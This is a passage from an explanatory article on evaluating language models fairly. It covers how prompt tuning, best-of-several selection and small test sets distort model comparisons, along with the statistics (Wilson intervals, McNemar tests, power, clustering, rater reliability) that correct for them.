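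Some of the gains came from repairing the format of the answers. The GSM8K script took the last number in a reply as the answer. One model correctly worked out that Tom had 91 trees left, but ended its sentence with "after 10 years", so the script recorded 10. The optimiser added an instruction to put the final answer at the end, and the model's overall score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%. On a document-reading task, another model went from 24.6% to 73.1%, and Sadjoli and colleagues give the example of a reply that had wrongly contained empty values. These are real improvements for a company choosing a model for its own software, but a more flexible script would have been a better fix than a tuned prompt for a researcher comparing the models' arithmetic.

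In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) examined how one party could change a ranking of embedding models by controlling the prompts. Embedding models turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. The researchers tested six small models on 11 English datasets, three of which measure how similar two texts are in meaning, with about 40 prompts per dataset. Any of the six models could take first place, including the one that normally came last, if it got its best prompts and the others got their worst.

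No one can give every model the same prompt-writing effort on the public leaderboard, because each contributor sets only their own model's prompts. Researchers writing a paper can, because they run all the models themselves. In a more realistic case, where one developer picks the best prompts and the rivals keep their defaults, a model called bge-large rose from fifth place to third. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen also found that most models' published scores were above the median for plausible prompts, as one would expect if developers report whichever prompt worked best during development. But some defaults were much worse than a typical prompt, so a default isn't a neutral baseline.

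### The same search helps some models and not others

In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (October 2026) ran six prompt optimisers on eight models, three times for each combination. They used 559 chess puzzles for tuning and another 559 for testing. Every model started from the same prompt, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." The table leaves out Jev 1.13, which picks from a list of legal moves without writing text.

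| Model | Tokens written per move at the start | Starting score | Score with the best optimiser | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 8,227 | 31.9% | 32.7% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,529 | 31.7% | none improved it | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 14 | 26.3% | 33.9% | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 14.5% | 16.3% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 11.6% | 12.3% | 0.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 15 | 8.5% | 10.4% | 2.0 |
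| GPT-4o Mini | 12 | 5.8% | 5.9% | 0.1 |

Flash Lite started behind GPT-5.6 Luna and Muse Spark and finished ahead of both. Its gain of 7.57 points is unlikely to be luck, since four of the six optimisers raised its score by at least 6 points. Another Google model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, proposed the new instructions, which might have favoured Flash Lite, but two of the four successful optimisers added only solved examples and didn't use that model. Flash Lite's lead over Luna is less certain, because a 2-point difference on 559 puzzles could disappear on a new set.

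None of the six optimisers improved GPT-5.6 Luna's average score. Two failed to find a better prompt and returned the original, and the other four lowered the score, one of them by 8.5 points. Luna and Muse Spark already wrote long replies before choosing a move, which fits the finding by Aali and colleagues that models that reason by default gain less. But reply length doesn't fully explain the differences, because Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o Mini wrote as little as Flash Lite and hardly improved.

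Lesort and colleagues then tested the tuned prompts on other models. Of 49 pairings, 31 raised the score, 16 lowered it and two left it unchanged. Flash Lite's prompt had helped Flash Lite a lot, but it lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6% with a prompt tuned for Jev, but at most 16.3% with the prompts from its own searches. A prompt tuned for one model can therefore raise or lower another model's score, and an evaluator can't tell which without running it.

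The study is a limited test of equal effort. The team used each optimiser's standard settings and did not equalise computing power. They also started from a deliberately minimal prompt of one plain sentence, so the gains don't show improvement over what a skilled person would write. The tuned prompts that helped with puzzles did not significantly improve the average quality of the models' moves in short games.

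A very high starting score can also hide the effect of prompt-writing. *Prompt Less, Smile More* (Dantanarayana, Kashmira and colleagues, 2025, since updated with newer models) compared four ways of building prompts. On 300 GSM8K problems, Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 98.3% and 99.0%, a difference of two problems. Even a perfect prompt could have added only 1.7 points to the lowest score. On HotpotQA, where questions require facts from more than one text, the same model scored between 67.0% and 70.0%. The GSM8K result is therefore weak evidence about whether prompt-writing matters for Opus 5.5 on harder tests.

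### Why the best of several prompts looks too good

The highest of several scores is partly luck, as noted earlier, and a short calculation shows how much. Let $\mu$ be the true accuracy of several equally good prompts and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the chance error in each score. The score of prompt $k$ is then $X_k = \mu + \sigma Z_k$, where $Z_k$ follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest of $K$ scores has the expected value

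$$E[\max_k X_k] = \mu + \sigma\, m_K, \qquad m_K = E[\max(Z_1, \dots, Z_K)]$$

To find $m_K$ for independent errors, note that the highest of the $Z_k$ is below a value $z$ only if all $K$ of them are. This has probability $\Phi(z)^K$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single one is below $z$. Differentiating gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging $z$ over that density gives

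$$m_K = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\, K\, \varphi(z)\, \Phi(z)^{K-1}\, dz$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The last column of the table shows the resulting bias when the noise is 2 points.

| Prompts tried, $K$ | $m_K$ | Bias with noise of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 4.3 |

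If researchers try eight prompts with a new method and report the best score, but try only one with a competing method, the new method will appear 2.8 points better on average when the two are equally good. If they try eight with each and the noise is the same, the biases cancel on average, although both scores are still too high.

Testing the prompts on the same items reduces the bias. If each pair of errors has correlation $\rho$, the bias shrinks to $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\; m_K$. With $\rho = 0.75$, the 2.8-point bias falls to 1.4 points.

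Real prompts usually differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is real. Suppose their true accuracies follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\tau$ and the errors are independent. The winner's expected lead over the average prompt then splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{m_K \sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}_{\text{apparent gain}} = \underbrace{m_K\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{real gain}} + \underbrace{m_K\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}}_{\text{luck}}$$

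With eight prompts and both $\tau$ and $\sigma$ equal to 2 points, the best prompt appears 4 points better than average. About 2 of those points are real, and the other 2 will disappear on new items.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who submits many versions of a model and publishes only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two models' replies, and the votes produce ratings on the Elo scale. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants there and published only the top score. Messing estimated how many Elo points a developer would gain from luck alone by choosing the best of 27. The first column of figures uses a sample of 4,676 comparisons, with a median of 163 per model. The second projects the result to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch on the live leaderboard.

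| Who decides the winner | Sample | Projected to 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One LLM judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Average of three LLM judges with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

A lead of 45 Elo points corresponds to winning about 56% of comparisons, and a lead of 10 to winning about 51%. More votes reduce the luck from who votes and which replies they see, so the human figure falls to 10. They don't reduce the advantage of picking variants that happen to suit one judge and prompt, so that figure stays at 41. These are estimates of how much luck could add, but they don't show how much of Llama 4's published score was luck, because the 27 variants may have differed in quality.

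### Choosing on separate items

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and report its score on another. The winner's lucky errors belong to the items used for choosing, so they don't carry over to the new ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls failure to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests splitting a benchmark into three parts that share no items:

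- an exploratory set of perhaps 2 to 5 items, for reading replies and spotting obvious problems;
- a tuning set of 70% to 80% of the items, for comparing prompts and settings;
- an evaluation set of 20% to 30%, which the evaluator does not look at until tuning is over.

The network notes that the number of items matters more than the percentages, and that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large tuning set. But the split would leave only about 50 to 75 of the 248 Ferretti items for the final score. Using a quarter of the items roughly doubles the chance error in that score.

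Automatic optimisers need a lot of examples too. Aali and colleagues give the intended minimum as 50 for BFRS and 200 for MIPROv2. Taking 50 from the Ferretti set would leave 198 for testing, and taking 200 would leave 48. In the team's own tests on MMLU-Pro, MIPROv2 had only 35 training and 35 validation examples, fewer than the intended minimum. It lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score to 56.5%, from 64.7% with the default prompt and 68.5% with plain step-by-step reasoning. A single run can't show that the shortage caused the drop, but it isn't safe to assume that an optimised prompt is at least as good as the original.

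The formula for the real gain shows why a small tuning set helps little. Suppose eight prompts have true accuracies around 70% that vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Picking the truly best one would gain 2.8 points over the average. With 50 tuning items, the noise in each score is about 6.5 points and the expected real gain is only 0.8. With 200 items, the noise is 3.2 points and the gain is 1.5. Shared errors would make both gains somewhat larger. An evaluator with 248 items would therefore have to set aside a fifth of them for tuning to gain 0.8 points, or most of them to gain 1.5.

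Cross-validation scores every item with a prompt that the item did not help to choose. The evaluator splits the 248 items into two halves, chooses the best of the eight prompts on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and averages the two results. The evaluator may choose a different prompt on each half, so the result describes the method of choosing rather than one particular prompt. Cross-validation fails if the person who wrote the prompts had already studied the model's mistakes on all 248 items, because the prompts then contain information about the test.

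For most small semantic benchmarks, it is simpler to average over several prompts than to choose one. An evaluator can write reasonable prompts in advance, run every model on all of them and report the mean score, which has no selection bias. The mean does not show how well a model does with its best prompt, but a small benchmark cannot measure that well.

### Setting and reporting an effort budget

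Before equalising effort, an evaluator should make sure that every model gets the same information. Dantanarayana and colleagues checked the final prompts of three competing methods, by hand and with a language model's help, and added any requirement that one of them lacked. In their tests of a customer-service application, the basic version did not explain which requests to send to which department, and it handled 21.9% of requests correctly. Four added instructions raised this to 85.6%, and two more raised it to 91.0%. Without the check, a rival method could have lost by a wide margin just because its prompt left out the rules. For a thematic fit test, each model's prompt should explain what the role names mean and whether the rating concerns frequency or fit.

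The evaluator then has to decide whether to equalise the number of prompts, the spending or the hours of work, which can lead to very different comparisons. In the chess study, 1,000 moves with the starting prompt cost $0.17 for Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite and $1.92 for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the same money would buy about 11 times as many trials for Flash Lite. A customer with a fixed budget may want to compare the models at equal spending. A researcher asking which model knows more about word meaning should equalise the number of prompts and report the cost separately.

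Researchers can also fix a target score and measure the effort needed to reach it. Dantanarayana and colleagues gave a coding agent two applications with missing instructions and had it revise them until they reached a target score on a set of development tests. Writing ordinary prompts took 1.86 times as many tokens as the team's own method on one application and 1.55 times as many on the other. The two methods had similar scores on separate final tests. The team treats tokens as a rough stand-in for human effort, which is a large assumption, but others can at least check the count.

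Safety tests that look for a model's best score instead require evaluators to do as much as they can to raise it, which is called elicitation. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that elicitation can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. The institute's checklist asks researchers to set a suitable baseline, run a pilot study, keep tuning data separate from test data and report both failed and successful attempts. It covers tools and software for multi-step work as well as prompts. The institute also relates elicitation to the skills and resources of different attackers, so evaluators can base their budget on what a lone amateur could try in a weekend or what a well-funded group could try in a month.

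Evaluators can always revise a prompt further, so they need a rule for when to stop. One approach is to read the failures and sort them by cause. A refusal, a cut-off instruction or a broken tool is weak evidence of what the model can do, and the evaluator should fix it. If the model gets a difficult concept wrong, more prompt-writing may not help. The evaluator can stop when no easy fixes remain and a serious attempt to fix the main remaining causes of failure hasn't worked. A second team can then try to raise the score on new items, and if they do so easily, the first team stopped too soon.

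The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science accepts both approaches. It says scoring criteria should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do. It also tells evaluators to log how each change to a prompt affected the score. When comparing models, evaluators should also publish which model the prompt writers worked with, how many prompt versions each model got, how much the search cost and which items the writers used to choose between versions. They should include the score with the starting prompt, so that readers can see how much of the result came from tuning.

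Spending equal effort on separate prompts for each model is usually the better basis for a comparison. Giving every model the same prompt takes less work, but it favours the model on which the author developed that prompt. Trying to find the best possible prompt for each model is harder to check, because the result depends on the evaluator's skill and patience, and evaluators may know one company's models better than another's. Even with equal effort, which model scores higher can depend on how much effort each receives. In the chess study, Luna scored higher than Flash Lite before prompt tuning and lower after it. Evaluators can show such changes by reporting scores at two or three levels of effort, for example with one prompt, with eight and with an optimiser.

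If the claim is that Model A is better than Model B, any extra effort should go to Model B. Suppose A leads by 4 points after eight prompts each. The evaluator could write another 20 prompts for B, choose the best one using some of the items, and test it on the rest. If B catches up, the original lead depended on the prompts. If B still trails, the claim has more support than it would after another 20 prompts for A, although a better prompt for B may still exist.

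## What a small test set can and cannot show

Suppose evaluators put equal effort into writing prompts for two models and mark the answers correctly. Model A gets 80 of 100 items right and Model B gets 75. Another 100 items of the same kind might have produced a tie or reversed the order, because the models differ in which items they get right. In a small benchmark, this error from the choice of items is often larger than the gap an evaluator wants to measure.

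### Accuracy on these items or on all items like them

How much the choice of items matters depends on what the score is meant to describe. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is a model's performance on the fixed set of items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is its expected performance on all the items of that kind that the benchmark could have contained.

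The notation in Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the difference precise. Let $s_i$ be the mark on item $i$ in one run. It is the sum of $x_i$, the average mark over many runs, and $\epsilon_i$, the chance variation in this run, which has variance $\sigma_i^2$. For $n$ items drawn independently,

$$\text{benchmark accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i, \qquad \text{generalized accuracy} = \mathbb{E}[x]$$

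The average mark $\bar{s}$ estimates both, but with different amounts of error:

$$\text{Var}_{\text{benchmark}}(\bar{s}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sigma_i^2, \qquad \text{Var}_{\text{generalized}}(\bar{s}) = \frac{\text{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

Suppose a model gives the same answers in every run and gets 32 of 40 items right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, but its generalized accuracy could easily be 70% or 88%. NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company whose software handles just those 40 requests needs only the benchmark accuracy, but the claim that a model "understands thematic fit" is about generalized accuracy.

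Psychologists had the same problem long before language models. In 1973 Herbert H. Clark named it the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell the thought experiment behind it. Two researchers ask whether people do better at some task with nouns or with verbs, when there is no difference. Each picks a fixed sample of nouns and verbs and tests many people on it. One sample happens to contain easy nouns and the other easy verbs, so the researchers reach opposite conclusions, both statistically significant. Testing more people on the same words would only make each researcher more confident.

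In a model evaluation, extra runs and extra models correspond to the extra people. Testing twenty models on the same 40 items does not give 800 independent items. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* shows how large the error can be. In Forster and Dickinson's simulations, tests that allowed only for the choice of people, or only for the choice of words, could produce false positives at least ten times as often as intended, which for an intended rate of 5% means at least half the time.

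Ball and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-4, a model from 2023. They asked it how many times one of two words appeared in a list of 20. With "mango" and "peach" it was right in 48.2% of 500 trials, and with "airedale" and "aspidistra" in 29.6%. The usual margin of error for 500 trials is about 4 percentage points. That margin applies only to the words tested, so someone who used only the fruit names to estimate how well GPT-4 counts in general would have been badly wrong.

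All the margins below assume that the items are a random sample of the kind being tested. This is rarely true of semantic benchmarks, because their authors choose the words, so the margins are best read as a minimum. They also leave out the error from the choice of prompt.

### The margin around one score

For right-or-wrong marks, the usual standard error and 95% interval are

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}, \qquad \hat{p} \pm 1.96 \times SE$$

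where $\hat{p}$ is the observed accuracy. At 80%, the margin is about 12 points for 40 items, 8 for 100, 4 for 414 and 2.5 for 1,000.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent marks follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated datasets of 3 to 100 items with known true accuracies, counting how often the interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 items, the 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the rate was lower for smaller sets.

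The formula's main fault is that it estimates the standard error from the observed score. A model with a true accuracy of 95% has a 13% chance of getting all 40 items right. If it does, the formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 100% to 100%, which misses the true value. For scores just below 100%, the interval can also extend past 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which works out the error from each candidate value of the true accuracy instead of from the observed score. With $z = 1.96$, its limits are

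$$\frac{\hat{p} + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

| Result | Usual 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 right | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 39 of 40 right | 92.7% to 102.3% | 87.1% to 99.6% |
| 32 of 40 right | 67.6% to 92.4% | 65.2% to 89.5% |
| 80 of 100 right | 72.2% to 87.8% | 71.1% to 86.7% |
| 80% of 414 right | 76.1% to 83.9% | 75.9% to 83.6% |
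| 800 of 1,000 right | 77.5% to 82.5% | 77.4% to 82.4% |

Their other recommendation is a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the probability of each possible accuracy follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+k$ and $1+n-k$, and the interval covers its middle 95%. For 20 right out of 20, it runs from 83.9% to 99.9%. Standard statistical software computes both intervals in a line or two, so there is little reason to use the old formula on a small set.

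Many evaluators use the bootstrap instead, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed marks and records how the average varies. It has the same weakness, because a sample drawn from 20 right answers contains only right answers. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also warns against bootstrap intervals for sets of fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software, evalstats, chooses a method based on the set's size and the type of mark, and reports no statistics for sets of fewer than 15 items. Arawjo also cites a count of over 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

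Repeated runs can narrow the interval only up to a point. In an example of Miller's, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Averaging over many runs can then remove at most two-thirds of the variance, because the remaining third comes from the choice of items. Setting the temperature to zero in this example rounds each of these chances to 0 or 1. The variance is then as large as in a single run at temperature 1, and rerunning the test cannot reduce it.

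When resources are limited, whether to add more items or more runs depends on the task. NIST's announcement describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on any one question but varied more from question to question. On questions about whether an argument is valid, the reverse was true. The first task would therefore benefit more from extra items, and the second from extra runs.

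### Comparing two models on the same items

Two models' separate intervals are a poor guide to which model is better, because the same items are usually hard for both. Comparing the models item by item is more precise. The 80 and 75 correct answers from the start of this section could break down as follows.

| | Model B right | Model B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model A right | 71 | 9 |
| Model A wrong | 4 | 16 |

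The 87 items on which the models got the same mark do not help to separate them. If the models were equally good, each of the other 13 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The exact form of McNemar's test asks how often 13 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 4:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=9}^{13}\binom{13}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{13} = 2 \times \frac{1093}{8192} = 0.27$$

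Equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 27% of the time, so the 5-point lead is weak evidence. With 13 disagreements, Model A would need to win 11 to 2, a lead of 9 points, to get below the conventional threshold of 0.05. With five or fewer disagreements, no result can fall below that threshold. For larger numbers of disagreements, there is an approximate version of the test, and the software library *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) switches to it at 25.

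A $p$ of 0.27 doesn't show that the models are equal either. The standard error of the paired difference is about 3.6 points, which gives a rough 95% interval from 2 points in B's favour to 12 in A's. If the evaluator had treated the scores as coming from separate sets of items, the standard error would have been 5.9 points. Getting the smaller error requires only that the evaluator keep the mark on every item, and readers can repeat the test only if the evaluator publishes those marks.

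An evaluator can also work out in advance how many items a comparison needs. Power is the probability that a test will give a significant result when a gap of a given size really exists, and the usual target is 80%. Let $\delta$ be the true gap and $d$ the proportion of items on which the models get different marks. The difference on an item is 1, 0 or -1, so its variance is $d - \delta^2$, and Miller's formula for the number of items becomes

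$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For a 3-point gap between models that disagree on 10% of items, this gives about 860.

| True gap | Models disagree on 10% of items | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 864 | 1,736 | 2,608 |
| 5 points | 306 | 620 | 934 |
| 10 points | 71 | 149 | 228 |

The formula slightly underestimates the number of items needed when there are few disagreements. Where it gives 71 items, the exact test needs 78. Miller's own example, which uses probabilities instead of right-or-wrong marks, needs 969 items to detect a 3-point gap, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. Few semantic benchmarks have close to that many. With 248 right-or-wrong items and 10% disagreement, an evaluator could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.5 points or more.

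In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) checked whether language researchers had been using large enough test sets. They estimated that WNLI, a popular test with 147 items, could reliably detect only improvements of at least 5.26 points over the best model of the time. Papers claiming a new record on it reported an average gain of 1.72 points. Only 46% of the accuracy comparisons they collected had enough statistical power. The models are out of date, but the same arithmetic applies to current ones.

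Low power also distorts the results that reach significance. Suppose the true gap is 3 points, the models disagree on 10% of items and the test has 100 items. The observed lead must exceed 6 points to be significant, which happens about 15% of the time. Every significant result in the right direction will be at least twice the true gap. If researchers publish only significant results, many of the published differences will be exaggerated. Card and colleagues recommend simulating the planned comparison many times under plausible assumptions before collecting any data.

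Comparing many models at once requires even stronger evidence for each difference. Five models make ten pairs, and if all five were equally good, the chance of at least one false alarm would be well above 5%. Holm's correction guards against this by testing the smallest of the ten $p$-values against 0.05/10, the next against 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first failure. For the strongest result to pass, thirteen disagreements would have to split at least 12 to 1.

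Even on a very large benchmark, gaps between models can fail this stricter test. Chandrahas reanalysed published MMLU scores for nine models from 2024 and earlier. With 14,042 questions and 36 pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points, and by a rough calculation each would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. The results for individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which might have separated some of these neighbours.

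### Items that come in groups

All these calculations treat each item as a separate piece of evidence. Thematic fit items often share a verb, though, and a model that misreads one verb may misjudge every noun paired with it. Suppose 414 items consist of 18 verbs with 23 nouns each. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how similar the marks within a group are: 0 means that items with the same verb are no more alike than any others, and 1 means that they all get the same mark. For groups of equal size $m$, the number of independent items that would carry the same information is

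$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.1$, the 414 items are equivalent to about 130 independent items (414/3.2). At 80% accuracy, this increases the margin of error from 4 percentage points to 7. With $\rho = 1$, the test set would be equivalent to only 18 independent items, one for each verb. A researcher who can collect 414 ratings and wants to generalize to new verbs would therefore learn more by using 138 verbs with three nouns each, which would be equivalent to 345 independent items at $\rho = 0.1$.

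Miller measured the effect on three benchmarks with real models. The clustered standard error, which accounts for similar scores among items in the same group, was larger than the ordinary standard error on all three.

| Benchmark | Items | Groups | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
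| MGSM (arithmetic problems in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 |

DROP's standard error tripled, so its 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. RACE-H's standard error hardly changed, so a benchmark's layout alone isn't enough to predict the effect.

With few groups, the clustered formula itself becomes unreliable. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, it gave intervals that were too narrow on small test sets. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups was accurate at every size. An evaluator with 18 verbs could at least report the score for each verb, so readers can see whether two or three verbs account for the result.

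### Intervals for correlations with human ratings

Spearman correlations with human ratings need a different interval. Correlations can't exceed 1, so the error around a high one is lopsided. A standard approximation transforms the observed correlation $r$ to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

$$z = \operatorname{atanh}(r), \qquad SE_z \approx \sqrt{\frac{1 + r^2/2}{n - 3}}$$

The evaluator calculates $z \pm 1.96 \times SE_z$ and converts both ends back with $\tanh$. For a correlation of 0.60 on 100 items, $z$ is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.110. The ends are 0.477 and 0.909, which convert to correlations of 0.44 and 0.72. The table gives the interval around 0.60 for sets of several sizes. MC-30, RG-65 and WordSim-353 are older sets of the same kind as SimLex-999.

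| Items | Example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | MC-30 | 0.28 to 0.80 |
| 65 | RG-65 | 0.40 to 0.75 |
| 100 | | 0.44 to 0.72 |
| 248 | Ferretti's instruments | 0.51 to 0.68 |
| 353 | WordSim-353 | 0.52 to 0.67 |
| 414 | | 0.53 to 0.66 |
| 999 | SimLex-999 | 0.56 to 0.64 |

If the 414 items come in groups and carry the information of 130, the interval widens to roughly 0.46 to 0.71.

As with accuracy, two models that rated the same items need a paired comparison. Suppose their ratings of 248 items correlate at 0.65 and 0.60 with the same reference ratings, and at 0.8 with each other. A standard test for comparing such correlations gives a $p$ of about 0.10. If the models' ratings correlated at only 0.5 with each other, it would be about 0.27. These values are approximate for rank correlations, because the test is designed for ordinary ones. A published difference of 0.05 on a set of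 this size may be only noise, and readers can't tell without the ratings for each item.

### The ceiling set by disagreement among raters

Human ratings contain error too, which limits how high any model can score. If $k$ people rate every item and the average correlation between two of them is $r$, the reliability of their average rating is

$$R = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Reliability, $R$, is the proportion of the variance in the average ratings that reflects real differences between items. Even a model that predicted every item's true value exactly would have an expected correlation of only $\sqrt{R}$ with the panel's average ratings.

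| Raters per item | Raters correlate at 0.20 | At 0.40 | At 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With five raters whose ratings correlate at 0.40 with each other, a model whose ratings would correlate at 0.80 with the true values should score about 0.70. Gaps between models shrink in the same proportion, which makes them harder to detect. A researcher with a fixed budget has to divide it between more items and more raters per item.

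The ceiling can be much higher than the correlation between raters, though people often treat the two as the same. Raters of SimLex-999 correlated at 0.67, but with about 50 people per pair the ceiling is above 0.99. A model also needs to score higher than 0.67 to match a person, because one rater with typical agreement would be expected to correlate at about $\sqrt{0.67} = 0.82$ with the average of a large panel. A model at 0.75 therefore agrees with the panel less well than a typical person does, even though two people agree with each other less than that.

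The formula treats disagreement as random error that cancels out over many people, but some of it isn't random. If half the raters judge frequency and the other half judge fit, as could happen with "fingers", the average describes neither judgement, no matter how many people take part.

### How small word-similarity sets misled researchers

For years, researchers tested programs that embed single words on small sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. A program's score was the correlation between its similarity values and people's ratings. *A Survey of Word Embeddings Evaluation Methods* (2018) lists the main sets. RG-65, from 1965, has 65 pairs. MC-30, from 1991, uses 30 of those pairs: ten very similar, ten moderately similar and ten dissimilar. WordSim-353, from 2001, has 353 pairs.

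Two programs that score 0.60 and 0.75 on MC-30 could easily be equally good, because the test's interval is so wide. Good results on both MC-30 and RG-65 were also less impressive than they looked, because every pair in MC-30 is also in RG-65.

The other main problem was the meaning of the ratings, which a bigger set would not have fixed. Some researchers found the WordSim-353 instructions ambiguous between similarity and association. *Automated Generation of Multilingual Clusters for the Evaluation of Distributed Representations* (2016) cites "coffee" and "cup", which are associated but not similar, as a pair with high similarity ratings in some benchmarks. *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation* (2016) notes that pairs such as "singer" and "microphone" sometimes ranked above pairs of similar words. A program that learned which words occur together could therefore score well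 on a similarity test without representing similarity.

RG-65 had the opposite gap. It contained no pairs that were associated but dissimilar, so it couldn't show whether a program confused association with similarity. *Improving Reliability of Word Similarity Evaluation* reports that the best programs had reached the level of agreement between raters on most of these sets, although a simple check by hand would have suggested that they were still worse than people. The difference between rater agreement and the true ceiling could explain part of this, and the missing pairs could explain another part.

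SimLex-999 addressed the confusion with instructions that separated similarity from association. Its 500 raters agreed with one another more than the raters of earlier sets had. So the improvement came from a clearer question as well as from more pairs.

In *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016) argued that the field's reliance on word-similarity tests was unsustainable. *Deconstructing and reconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2019) cites evidence that scores on these tests do not always match performance in practical tasks. SimLex-999 was an exception, as its scores correlated highly with success at finding names and marking noun phrases in text. Thematic fit ratings need the same kind of evidence before anyone treats a high correlation with them as a sign of general skill with meaning.

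### What small sets do well

Small sets work well for detecting large effects. *Music I Care About* (2026), a benchmark of music perception, calculated that 300 items were enough to detect gaps of 6 points between models. In a check on six models, every gap of at least 3.5 points was significant.

Small test sets can also test a specific claim through controlled contrasts. Suppose an evaluator takes 40 verbs and pairs each with a suitable and an unsuitable instrument of similar frequency, such as "knife" and "spoon" for "cut". If a model prefers the suitable noun for 38 of the verbs, the Wilson interval for its accuracy runs from 83% to 99%, well above the 50% expected from guessing. Forty verbs are therefore enough to show that the model makes the distinction, but too few to rank it above a model that gets 36 right. Even if the second model missed the same two verbs and two others, the exact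 $p$ would be 0.5.

A few items can also disprove a universal claim. One clear failure is enough to refute "this model never confuses instruments with objects", if the evaluator has ruled out a marking error. Forty successes don't prove the claim, since a model that fails on 7% of such items would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 40.

Some items are also too expensive to collect in large numbers. Bowyer and colleagues give the example of CUAD, a set of 510 contracts labelled by law students and checked by lawyers at an estimated cost of $2 million. FrontierMath has around 300 problems, written with more than 60 mathematicians. Replacing such items with thousands of cheap ones would narrow the interval around the score but change what the score measures. If the answer key for the cheap items had errors, they would bias the score, and adding more items would not remove that bias.

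## Combining the error from prompts and the error from test items

The margins in the previous section account for the choice of items but not for the choice of prompt. An evaluator who runs 100 items under one template can estimate how much the score would change with 100 new items, but a new template could change it too. An estimate of the total error should include both sources, because the best way to reduce the total depends on which is larger.

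### One formula for both errors

Suppose an evaluator runs $N$ items under $V$ prompts, repeats every combination $R$ times and averages all the marks. Four sources of variation affect the average:

- *Items.* Some items are harder than others under every prompt.
- *Prompts.* Some prompts raise or lower the score on the whole test.
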